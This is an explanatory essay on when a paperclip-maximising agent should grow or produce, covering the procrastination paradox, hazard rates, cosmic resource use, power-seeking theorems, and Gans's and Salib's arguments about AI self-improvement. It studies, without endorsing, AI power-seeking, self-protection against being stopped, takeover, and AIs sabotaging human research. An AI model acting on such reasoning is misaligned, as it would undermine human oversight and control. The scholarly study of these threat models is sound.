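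Every successor reaches the same conclusion, so nobody ever presses the button.

The agent with the moving window fails because its preferences change. It may predict its later choices perfectly and still disagree with them, so it may want to bind its later self. The agents in the chain have no such disagreement. They already have a fixed, time-consistent goal, so giving them one would not help. They fail because each relies on its successor's reasoning, which relies on the next successor's, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses the button.

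The mistake is in the third step. To prove that step formally, the agent needs a theory that can prove that everything it proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, such a theory can prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which means it can prove its own consistency. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory able to express ordinary arithmetic can do this. The agent's theory is therefore inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including the false statement that someone will press the button.

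This problem can remain even if each agent has a different theory that proves the next agent's theory sound. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless chains of such theories. If all the theories include the usual axioms of arithmetic, they can be true only in nonstandard models, which are number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a theory could prove that someone presses the button at a step numbered by one of these extra numbers, so no agent would ever reach that step.

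Probabilities don't remove the problem either. In another version, the agents consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even programs that consult the same oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that some later agent will press it.

Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that anyone presses the button from step 5 onwards. The probability from step 6 onwards would also be below 1, because any press from step 6 onwards is also a press from step 5 onwards. But then the agent at step 5 would have to press the button, making the probability from step 5 onwards 1, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle can therefore only be consistent if it answers, for every starting step, that someone will certainly press the button. Since each agent hears this, none of them has to press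 it. The oracle's answers agree with one another at every step even if no agent ever presses the button.

### Ending the chain or discounting

The paradox disappears if the chain has a last agent. That agent knows nobody comes after it, so it presses the button, which means earlier agents were right to leave the button alone. A commenter compared the endless version to a proof by induction without a base case, in which every step depends on the next. A factory with a fixed deadline avoids the paradox because its chain of decisions ends.

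Discounting works for the button as well. If a press at the next step is worth 90% of a press now, an agent can no longer prove that leaving the button to its successor is just as good, so it presses at once.

Some readers doubted that the paradox matters, since no real chain of agents is endless. The usual reply is that any person can see that someone has to press the button, so a formal theory of reasoning that misses this may go wrong elsewhere too. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the theory, but it doesn't show that a real machine would behave this way. The more practical worry is that an agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code has to trust its successor's reasoning, even if it has no doubt that the successor will share its goal.

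Refusing to trust successors has a drawback too. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that changes its behaviour only if it can prove the change is at least as good as a default action. If it uses standard set theory, it can't prove that a successor using the same theory will reason soundly. It therefore presses the button, but it also can't justify harmless improvements to itself. They call this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

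The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to start with a strong theory and give each successor a slightly weaker one that its predecessor can vouch for. An agent whose theory starts seven levels up can justify seven rewrites. If the factory's growth depended on such rewrites, its growth phase would end after seven of them, no matter how distant the deadline was.

A more promising approach requires an agent to trust its successors only about certain claims. There are infinite chains of sound theories in which each theory trusts the next about claims such as "up to step n, the AI does not destroy the world", for every n. If such a claim is false, it fails at a specific step. However, no finite number of steps without a press can refute the claim that someone will eventually press the button.

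Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent with discounted rewards can put its comparisons between plans into the permitted form. Discounting sets a known limit on how much reward all the steps after any given date can add, so the agent can justify rewriting itself repeatedly. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. Their method also assumes a fixed upper limit on the reward at each step, so it doesn't cover a factory whose output can grow faster than the agent discounts it.

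## Slowing returns, physical limits and the risk of being stopped

In the simple model, capacity can grow at the same rate for ever. A real factory usually gets its best improvements first, and it eventually runs short of something, such as iron or space. It may also burn down before it has made anything.

### Upgrades that yield less each time

Suppose a factory has 365 days left and each upgrade closes it for 30 days. The first upgrade raises output by 100%, the next by 50%, then 25%, 12.5% and so on. Under the rule for a single upgrade, raising output by a fraction g is worthwhile if more than 30(1 + 1/g) days remain. The totals in the table are in days of the factory's original output.

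| Upgrade | Gain | Days needed | Days left | Total if the agent stops after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | – | – | 365 |
| 1 | 100% | 60 | 365 | 670 |
| 2 | 50% | 90 | 335 | 915 |
| 3 | 25% | 150 | 305 | about 1,031 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 270 | 275 | about 1,034 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 510 | 245 | about 964 |

The agent should stop after four upgrades. The fourth adds only about two days' worth of output, and a fifth would reduce output by 70 days' worth. If every upgrade doubled output, the agent would make 11 upgrades and produce only for the last 35 days.

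With falling returns, an agent with ten years would make seven upgrades and an agent with a century would make 11, which would take less than 1% of its time. Under constant growth, the agent would spend nearly all of the extra 90 years growing.

The switching rule from the simple model still works when growth slows gradually. The agent should start producing when the time left has fallen to 1/k, where k is now the growth rate at that moment. Suppose the growth rate falls linearly with the factory's size, from 0.5 a year for a tiny factory to zero for one that can make 10,000 paperclips a year. A factory that starts at 1,000 paperclips a year and has ten years should switch at about year 5.1, when it can make about 5,900 a year. The growth rate has fallen to about 0.2 a year by then, so 1/k is about 4.9 years, compared with two years if growth had stayed at 0.5. The factory makes about 28,800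 paperclips in all.

### A ceiling on capacity

Suppose that capacity grows at a rate of 0.5 a year until it reaches a ceiling of 10,000 paperclips a year. With a ten-year deadline, the factory reaches the ceiling after about 4.6 years, then produces until the deadline and makes about 53,900 paperclips. Extending the deadline by ten years would add 100,000 paperclips, whereas without the ceiling it would multiply the total by almost 150.

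The ceiling also means that an endless goal has a best plan, even if the agent doesn't discount. Each paperclip made during the growth phase would delay reaching the ceiling and reduce later output by more than one paperclip, as it would with a limit on how much output the owner values. The agent should therefore reinvest everything for 4.6 years and then produce forever.

However, a ceiling on output ends the upgrading only if the agent can reach it. The 30-day upgrades with falling returns bring output ever closer to about 4.77 times its original level but never reach it. With endless time, even a tiny permanent gain eventually makes up for 30 lost days, so another upgrade is always worthwhile.

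Discounting solves this problem more easily than it did under constant growth, because any positive discount rate would eventually make the agent stop upgrading, whereas under constant growth the rate had to be at least k. An agent that discounts at 10% a year should stop after seven upgrades, because the eighth adds 0.78% to output while the 30-day delay reduces the output's present value by about 0.82%.

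*Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (Camacho, Ruan and Zou, 2025) puts a ceiling on capital in an economic growth model. Camacho, Ruan and Zou argue that growth models neglect the finiteness of all tangible inputs to production. In their model, returns to investment stay constant up to the ceiling, capital wears out at a rate w, and consumption can't exceed output. The planner discounts the future but has no deadline, and each extra unit consumed at the same moment is worth less than the last. As in Ramsey's problem, η measures how quickly this value falls, and here it is between 0 and 1.

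| Discount rate r | Best plan |
| --- | --- |
| below k − w | build up capital to the ceiling, then consume as much as the economy can sustain for ever |
| from k − w up to k − w + ηw | let capital and consumption shrink together at the rate (r − k + w)/η |
| k − w + ηw or more | invest nothing, so that capital shrinks at the rate w |

Suppose k is 0.6, w is 0.1 and η is 1/2, and the economy starts with a tenth of the maximum capital. A planner who discounts at 0.1 a year consumes only about 5% of output at first. Consumption then more than doubles every year, and the economy reaches the ceiling after about 6.4 years. A planner who discounts at 0.52 lets the economy shrink by about 4% a year, and one who discounts at 0.55 or more lets it shrink by about 10% a year.

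With the ceiling, a best plan exists for this planner at any positive discount rate, rather than only at rates above 0.25 a year. Camacho and colleagues emphasise that patient planners reach the golden rule, which economists had thought impossible for a planner who discounts.

This result depends on returns staying constant up to the ceiling. In the factory whose growth slows gradually as output nears 10,000 paperclips a year, an agent with an endless goal and a discount rate of 0.25 should stop expanding at 5,000. At that point the factory's growth rate has fallen to 0.25, so further growth no longer makes up for the delay.

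For a paperclip maximiser, η is zero and the two thresholds in the table are the same. It therefore either grows to the ceiling as fast as it can or never reinvests.

### A constant risk of being stopped

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that something destroys or stops the agent. If h is constant, the agent has a probability of e^(−ht) of still running at time t, so a paperclip planned for that time adds only e^(−ht) to the expected number of paperclips. A discount rate of h would give the paperclip the same weight, so every formula for a discounting agent also applies to one that faces a constant hazard. If the agent also discounts at a rate r, the combined rate is r + h.

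Suppose the factory has a ten-year deadline, a growth rate of 0.5 and a hazard rate of 0.25, which means about a 22% chance each year that something stops it. The agent should switch to production at year 7.2, as it would with a discount rate of 0.25. This plan yields about 12,200 paperclips on average, compared with about 3,700 if the agent produces from the start. But the factory has only a 16% chance of surviving until year 7.2, so about five times out of six it makes nothing. The agent accepts this risk because it cares only about the average, though its owner might prefer to produce from the start.

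With an endless goal, there is therefore no best date to switch if the hazard rate is below k. Not knowing the hazard rate makes this worse. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1 a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.1. The 1% chance is enough to rule out a best date, because at the lower rate capacity grows faster than the risk accumulates, so the average total rises without limit as the agent postpones the switch.

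The risk may also apply only while the agent is growing, perhaps because each round of self-improvement could create an agent with other goals. A hazard rate of h during growth then has the same effect on the switch to producing as lowering the growth rate from k to k − h. With k at 0.5 and h at 0.1, the agent should switch 2.5 years before the deadline instead of two.

An agent has reason to reduce a hazard, unlike a discount rate. While the agent is growing, its average capacity, counting the cases where it doesn't survive as zero, rises at the growth rate minus the hazard rate, k − h. Cutting the hazard rate by one percentage point therefore has the same effect on this average as raising the growth rate by one point. A patient agent may therefore use part of its capacity to protect itself.

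### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent's own choices can also determine whether it survives. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* models an agent with a budget that rises or falls with the result of each action. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and gets no further rewards. It also can't lose more than it has, so if it has $1 left, an action that would otherwise lose $10 loses only $1.

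The limit on losses makes gambling attractive, but the prospect of future rewards makes survival valuable. A longer horizon means more future rewards, so it encourages caution.

In one of the paper's examples, a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so on average it pays nothing. Yet if only three rounds remain, the player should start with the gold coin. With the best play afterwards, the player then ends with $6.875 on average, compared with $6.50 after starting with silver.

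With ten rounds, the player should choose silver, because playing silver throughout leaves $11 for certain, while starting with gold leaves $10 on average. Working backwards from the last round shows that starting with gold is at least as good as silver in games of up to eight rounds and worse in longer ones.

In another example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which adds 1 point. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of removing 20, while an extreme answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of removing 100. On average, the moderate answer adds 7 points and the extreme one adds 4.5. But if the assistant has only 10 points and one round left, it can lose at most 10 with either answer. The moderate answer then adds 8 points on average and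 the extreme one adds 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

The paper proves more general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. Under certain conditions, an agent with a small budget chooses the safest action when its horizon is long, but near the end it chooses the action with the best possible gains, however bad the losses. The safest action can also be a poor one. For example, the assistant gains much less by asking for more detail than it would by giving a moderate answer.

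The owner may have to bear losses that the agent doesn't, and can't prevent a gamble by penalising bad results more heavily, because the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget. Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 points to 1,000 would make no difference to an assistant with 10 points. A larger reward for a safe alternative can work, if there is one that can't lead to the same bad result. A longer horizon can also help, but the smaller the difference in safety between two actions, the longer the horizon has to be before the agent prefers the safer one.

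How a risk affects a patient agent thus depends on whether the agent can avoid it. In the factory, a hazard the agent can't influence shortens the growth phase. In the coin game, the player can avoid the risk entirely, and has more reason to do so when its horizon is longer.

### Waiting for faster computers

Sometimes capacity grows without the agent doing anything. A researcher with a long calculation to run and the money for one computer can buy it now or wait for a faster one. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out how long she should wait if the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law.

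Suppose the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months, it will take only N × 2^(−s/18) months, so she finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. Waiting can bring the finish forward only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For a longer calculation, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the calculation always takes 26 months.

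A researcher whose calculation would take 41.2 months today should wait a year to start it. She will then finish 3.25 months earlier than if she had started at once. If the calculation would take ten years today, she should wait about 40 months, and will finish about five and a half years from now.

The formulas are the same as for a factory that must fill an order as soon as possible. Computing power grows at a rate of k = (ln 2)/18 a month, so 1/k is about 26 months. The researcher gives up early calculations, where the factory gives up early paperclips, and other people's investment makes the computers faster.

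She has to give up the early calculations only because she can afford just one computer. If she could buy one now and move the half-finished work to a better one later, she would have no reason to delay.

The rule spread to other computing projects. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a parallel computer built to study stars. It cites the 26-month limit and reports that processor speeds quadrupled soon after the machine was finished. A new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it at a lower price.

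*Simulations* (2012) makes the same calculation but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A researcher who relies on it could wait 40 months for a computer that is hardly faster than today's. The agent runs a similar risk if it relies on the factory's growth rate, because it may go years without output before it finds out that growth has slowed.

### What delay costs on a cosmic scale

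The longest horizons in this debate cover the future of the universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while the energy of the stars goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars, each of which could power 10^42 computing operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at once. Each second of delay in colonising it would then lose about 10^29 potential lives. Even if only biological people count, with 10^10 living around each star, more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost each second.

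Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only about 1% of what could be gained from them. Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

A ceiling on capacity explains why a delay reduces total output by such a small proportion. If a factory without a ceiling starts growing a year late, it loses 39% of its total output, however distant the deadline. If its capacity can't exceed 10,000 paperclips a year and it has 1,000 years, the same delay loses it only 0.1%. Bostrom's argument assumes that colonisation also reaches a limit early in the life of the galaxies, and that lives in the distant future count as much as present ones, or nearly so.

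Delay also means losing matter to the expansion of the universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that most of the matter now within a civilisation's reach will eventually be too far away to use. Groups of galaxies that gravity does not bind to each other will be completely separate in about 100 billion years. A civilisation could bring distant matter home first, but moving it would use up most of it. Even if colonists spread at the speed of light and could use every kind of matter, only about 7.7% of the reachable mass would be left, though that is still about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster.

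### Waiting for a colder universe

Although a civilisation has these reasons to gather resources early, it might do better to use them much later. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that wants to carry out as much computation as possible. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is proportional to temperature. Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to erase information to correct errors. Since the universe is cooling as it expands, the civilisation could erase more bits with the same energy if it waited.

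Waiting for the universe to cool could greatly increase the computation that a given amount of energy can power. The universe's background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will have fallen by a factor of 10^30. The Earth's mass, converted into energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we might not see alien civilisations because they are waiting for this cooling. They call this aestivation, the term for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

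Such a civilisation would eventually stop waiting. In an expanding universe like ours, faint radiation keeps the temperature from falling below about 2.7 × 10^(−30) degrees above absolute zero, and waiting gains nothing once the background is that cold. This minimum temperature has the same effect as the factory's ceiling, and Sandberg and colleagues point out that it avoids the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

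When the civilisation starts computing, it should do so slowly, because its waste heat warms its computers. Halving the power raises total computation by about 19%, as long as this heat determines the computers' temperature.

Waiting this long makes sense only for a maximiser that is extremely patient and safe. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years means the value of energy doubles only about every 14 billion years. By the rule for hazards, the discount rate and the hazard rate must then add up to less than about one in 20 billion a year.

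Sandberg and colleagues accept that danger justifies discounting, but expect a mature civilisation to have reduced its risks to a minimum. It could slow down or pause its thinking so that the wait would seem short. Machines guarding it could keep adding backup copies, and the chance of losing them all could fall fast enough that the civilisation might survive indefinitely. With a possible gain of 10^30, even a small chance of survival would be enough to justify waiting. But this requires the hazard rate to keep falling, and some dangers, such as a hostile civilisation, could threaten all the copies at once.

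In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that a civilisation doesn't have to choose between computing now and computing later. Erasing information produces entropy, or disorder, and the argument for waiting assumes that this entropy must go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder and could absorb it instead.

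For example, a civilisation could run a heat engine between a hot object and a cold one and use the work to erase information. The entropy would end up in the colder object, and the civilisation could continue until the two were equally warm. The number of bits it could erase depends only on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space. If it kept the objects insulated, it would also still have all their energy to use once the universe was colder.

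Waiting would matter only once everything the civilisation controlled had reached the same temperature. It could then get work only from the temperature difference between this matter and the colder background. Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy strategy, which uses this difference as soon as it appears, with a patient one, which waits until the background is as cold as it will get.

If the matter is at temperature R and the background at temperature B, the number of bits the civilisation can erase before the two are equal is proportional to

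R/B − 1 − ln(R/B).

Suppose a civilisation's matter is twice as warm as the background. If the civilisation uses the temperature difference at once, it gets 0.31 units of erasure. If it waits until the background is 1,000 times colder, it gets about 1,991 units, or roughly 6,500 times as much. A civilisation that uses the difference at once gains almost nothing afterwards, because its matter is then as cold as the background and the two cool together in tiny steps. Each step yields an amount proportional to the square of the temperature drop, so the total stays very small even over many steps.

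Even at this stage, the civilisation could avoid waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using it to absorb more entropy. It could repeat this until it had used all the matter within reach. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling of the universe as another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter with no other use.

The reply by Bennett and colleagues removes the reason for waiting in the present universe, as long as the civilisation can control its matter almost perfectly. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly, although he and his co-authors didn't endorse the model built from that argument. Bennett and colleagues are less certain about the very distant future, where imperfect insulation and the thinning of the background radiation could change the result. *Slysh haloes* (2026),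 which proposes searching for the waste heat of cold alien computers, still describes the case for waiting as disputed. It adds that even a waiting civilisation would need some machines to monitor and maintain its resources now.

The reply applies to more than computation. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that wants to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art, losing energy mainly to friction. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would have good reason to secure distant matter before the expansion of the universe carried it away, but no reason to wait until space was colder to use it.

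## Whether a maximiser would want to improve itself at all

A paperclip maximiser with enough time improves its factory first because this leads to more paperclips. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most other goals favour growth too. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent that improves itself gains power in this sense, but it benefits only if it still has the same goal afterwards. Most doubts about self-improvement concern that condition.

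### Measuring power

In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so a higher γ means a more patient agent.

The power of a state depends on how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

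POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

In the main example, an agent stands at a junction. It can shut down, which leaves it in a single state for ever, or take the left or right corridor. Each corridor leads to two connected rooms. On the right, the agent can stay in either room. On the left, it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after one step.

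Suppose each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A room on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can pick the better room and stay there. The left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and approaches 0.58 for a very patient agent. This is below 2/3 because the agent can use the other room only every second step.

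Turner and colleagues proved that, at every value of γ, most reward functions favour going right over going left. By "most" they mean that, of all the ways to redistribute any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. If one arrangement makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards on the two sides makes going right strictly better, because the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left. Each arrangement that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some that favour right have no partner.

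The strength of this tendency depends on γ. When γ is 0, the agent looks only at the next state, so with random rewards, going left, going right and shutting down are each best a third of the time. As γ approaches 1, going right is best about 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%.

### What patience changes

The result for every γ applies only if one set of possible futures contains an exact copy of another, including the timing. A factory upgrade doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that produces can enter its producing state at once and stay there, while an agent that upgrades must first spend 30 days in other states. The result shouldn't cover this case, since an agent that discounts steeply enough should leave the factory as it is.

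Turner and colleagues have a result that applies more widely, for agents with γ equal to 1. Such an agent judges a plan by its average reward per step in the long run, so losing reward for a limited time doesn't affect its judgement. It tends to end up in the part of its world that offers the most final states. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore lead a patient agent to avoid dying, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

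An upgraded factory that can run at either the old speed or the new one also has more possible end states, so this result favours upgrading. But it does so for an agent that loses nothing by closing the factory for 30 days, and such an agent would have good reason to upgrade anyway. The result also covers only where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

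*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) suggests that greedier agents might gather short-term power and far-sighted agents long-term power. Suppose one hall opens onto three rooms that all lead to the same final room, while another opens onto a single corridor that leads to a choice of two final rooms. With random rewards, the first hall gives more power if the discount factor γ is below 0.6, and the second if it is above 0.6. Turner also extends the theorems to many suboptimal ways of making decisions.

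### From most goals to one goal

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't show that artificial agents would disempower humanity. He grants that power helps with many goals, and isn't surprised that agents would try to become better able to achieve their goals. But people and artificial agents can have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

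Thorstad's most direct objection to the theorems is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If an agent at the junction values shutdown at 3, each room on the left at 2 and each room on the right at 1, it will shut down. Most rearrangements of those numbers would lead it to do something else, but this is evidence about the agent's behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad argues that this may not be true of a capable agent with reasonable training.

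Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, so counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

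These objections matter less for a paperclip maximiser, because its only goal is known. It would value every state in Dreamland at zero paperclips and stay out. But because the goal is known, the theorems also add little to what the factory model already shows.

### When power can't rank the options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the general claim without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. In the paper, agents care about final outcomes, and each position they can reach lets them bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more.

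Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to pick it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The result applies directly to one kind of self-improvement, learning to draw more information from existing evidence. If this improvement takes no time or other resources, the agent loses no options, because it can always ignore what it learns.

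Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely take such a simple form, since most actions rule out something that another action would allow. With 100 days left, for example, the factory can make up to 100,000 paperclips if the agent produces now, or up to 140,000 after a 30-day upgrade. If only the final total matters, upgrading gives the agent more power. But the agent's goal might be to make 20,000 paperclips by day 20, which is possible only if the factory stays open. If such goals are possible, neither choice allows everything the other does.

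Power can also be defined more loosely, by how wide an agent's range of possibilities is, regardless of which outcomes it can bring about. More choices can then be ranked by power, but we can conclude only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to pick the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may often help little with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power unless we know its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that any other position offers, whatever its goals.

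### Gans's paperclip AI that holds back

The agent discussed so far keeps its goal as it gains power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) considers a paperclip maximiser that can gain power only by creating another AI, which might act against it.

He borrows a model of a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. It contains many people, ranked by strength from 0 to 1, and a paperclip AI that starts with no strength and no resources. In the first version, the AI takes the resources of everyone weaker than itself and uses some of them to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, and the first increase requires none, the AI becomes the strongest agent and takes everything.

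Gans then makes two further assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only by employing one that specialises in gaining power. The moves come in this order:

1. A person decides whether to switch on the paperclip AI.
2. The paperclip AI decides whether to switch on a research AI or a power AI.
3. Any AI it switches on can make the same choice.
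4. Each agent takes what it can from weaker ones.

The creator of an AI, whether human or machine, loses control of it when three conditions all hold: the AI has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than are available from agents no stronger than its creator, and becomes stronger than its creator.

A power AI meets all three. It spends whatever it gets on gaining more power, starting with the paperclip AI's own resources, so there will be no paperclips if the paperclip AI switches it on and some if it doesn't. The paperclip AI can foresee this and leaves the power AI off, so the person who switches on the paperclip AI can be confident of keeping control.

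Gans's paperclip AI switches on research AIs because they have no strength and it can withhold resources from them. Like the paperclip AI, a research AI won't switch on a power AI, because it would lose its own resources. The paperclip AI therefore gives up power over others, but it can still grow by improving its methods. It gets its materials by trading with people, who are no worse off for its existence.

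Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI designed the power AI to hand over what it takes, the power AI could never be certain that its job was done. It would have a reason to stay switched on and keep gathering strength in case someone needed it again, using resources that could have become paperclips.

This reply shows that the power AI might waste resources, but not that it would leave none for paperclips. If the power AI conquered the world and handed over a tenth of what it took, the paperclip AI could still be far better off. Gans accepts that his result also depends on self-improvement producing a separate agent. If an AI can improve while remaining committed to its original goal, it will seek power after all. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI can improve in this way.

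### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable and makes a broader argument. The usual reasons for fearing advanced AI are that capable systems can have any goal, that many goals give them a motive to take resources, and that aligning them (making their goals match their creator's) is hard. Salib argues that these reasons should also make an AI fear creating a more capable one. His argument covers several kinds of improvement.

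| Improvement | How it could work against the AI's goal |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new AI | The new AI may learn a different goal and compete for resources |
| Retraining itself | The retrained AI may no longer want what the original wanted |
| Making exact copies | Copies that each count only their own paperclips become rivals, and large groups can act in ways no member intends |
| Building faster hardware | This is less risky, but much faster thinking could still change the AI's priorities, and people may notice the work |

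The main danger is goal misgeneralisation, where an AI learns in training to pursue something that only correlated with the intended goal. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI never valued paperclips themselves, so by its standards the successor wastes metal that could have been bent.

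Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of self-improvement and aligning a successor. An AI that can improve itself first will do so until it recognises the risk, then stop. One that recognises the risk first will wait. An AI that can align its successors before it recognises the risk, or before it needs to act on that risk, never has a reason to pause.

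Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. If alignment turned out to be easy, AIs could improve without pausing, but people would probably solve it soon too.

An AI that would prefer to wait might still join a race if others were improving themselves. Salib expects AIs to avoid such races more easily than people can, because they could show each other their code and few of them would be able to improve themselves at first. They might even sabotage human research to keep people from building more capable systems. But people could build those systems before the AIs stopped them.

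### Is copying a goal easier than specifying human values?

A common reply is that a paperclip maximiser has a much easier alignment problem than people do. Human values are vague and nobody has written them down in full, whereas the paperclip maximiser has a goal in its code that it could copy into its successor.

Salib answers that the code an AI's designers wrote may not contain its real goal. An AI can copy the formula for the rewards it received in training, but the goal it learned may be spread across billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To pass that goal on to a more capable successor, the AI would have to understand its own workings far better than anyone now understands such systems. Even an explicit goal may not be in a separate piece of code that the AI can copy and reuse.

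Each side is right about a different kind of agent. The paperclip maximiser of the thought experiment has an explicit goal by definition, and if it counts every paperclip in the universe, its copies aren't rivals. An AI that learned its goal through training may face the difficulty Salib describes, and it might not be a paperclip maximiser even if its designers tried to make one.

### When the gamble pays

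A further reply is that the AI doesn't need to be sure of keeping its goal. Suppose an improvement keeps the goal with probability q and multiplies output by m. If the AI loses its goal, it gets no paperclips. On average, improving then yields qm times as many paperclips as staying the same, so it pays when

qm > 1.

A maximiser that values every paperclip equally should accept even a 99% chance of failure if success would multiply its output by more than 100. People deciding whether to build an advanced AI have reason to be more careful, because their values are similar enough that they can wait for someone else to solve alignment. A paperclip maximiser can't expect anyone else to build a successor that wants paperclips.

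In Gans's model, q is zero for a power AI, so no gain is large enough. The model also assumes that failure leaves nothing. If the AI would still get a fraction f of its original output after a failure, the condition becomes

qm + (1 − q)f > 1.

If the successor left the old factory alone, f would be 1 and any m above 1 would make the improvement worthwhile. The gamble also looks better if staying the same is dangerous. For example, if a rival had a 1/2 chance of destroying an AI that didn't improve, qm would only have to exceed 1/2.

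For a single upgrade that closes the factory for d days, let m be the increase in daily output. The upgrade pays if

D > dqm/(qm − 1),

where D is the number of days left. This is the original factory rule with qm in place of m. For a 30-day upgrade that doubles output, the minimum rises from 60 days to 67.5 if q is 0.9 and to 180 if q is 0.6. If q is 0.5 or less, it never pays, because one doubling can't make up for the risk, however much time is left.

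A distant deadline matters far more if one risky step makes all later growth possible. Suppose the factory can't grow unless the agent first rewrites its own software. If the rewrite leaves its goal unchanged, capacity can grow safely at a rate k of 0.5 a year. The table compares the best plan after a successful rewrite with producing from the start.

| Deadline | Increase in total output, m | Chance of keeping the goal needed |
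| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | none | the rewrite never pays |
| 5 years | about 1.8 times | more than 56% |
| 10 years | about 11 times | more than 9% |
| 20 years | about 810 times | more than 0.12% |
| 50 years | about 1 billion times | more than about one in a billion |

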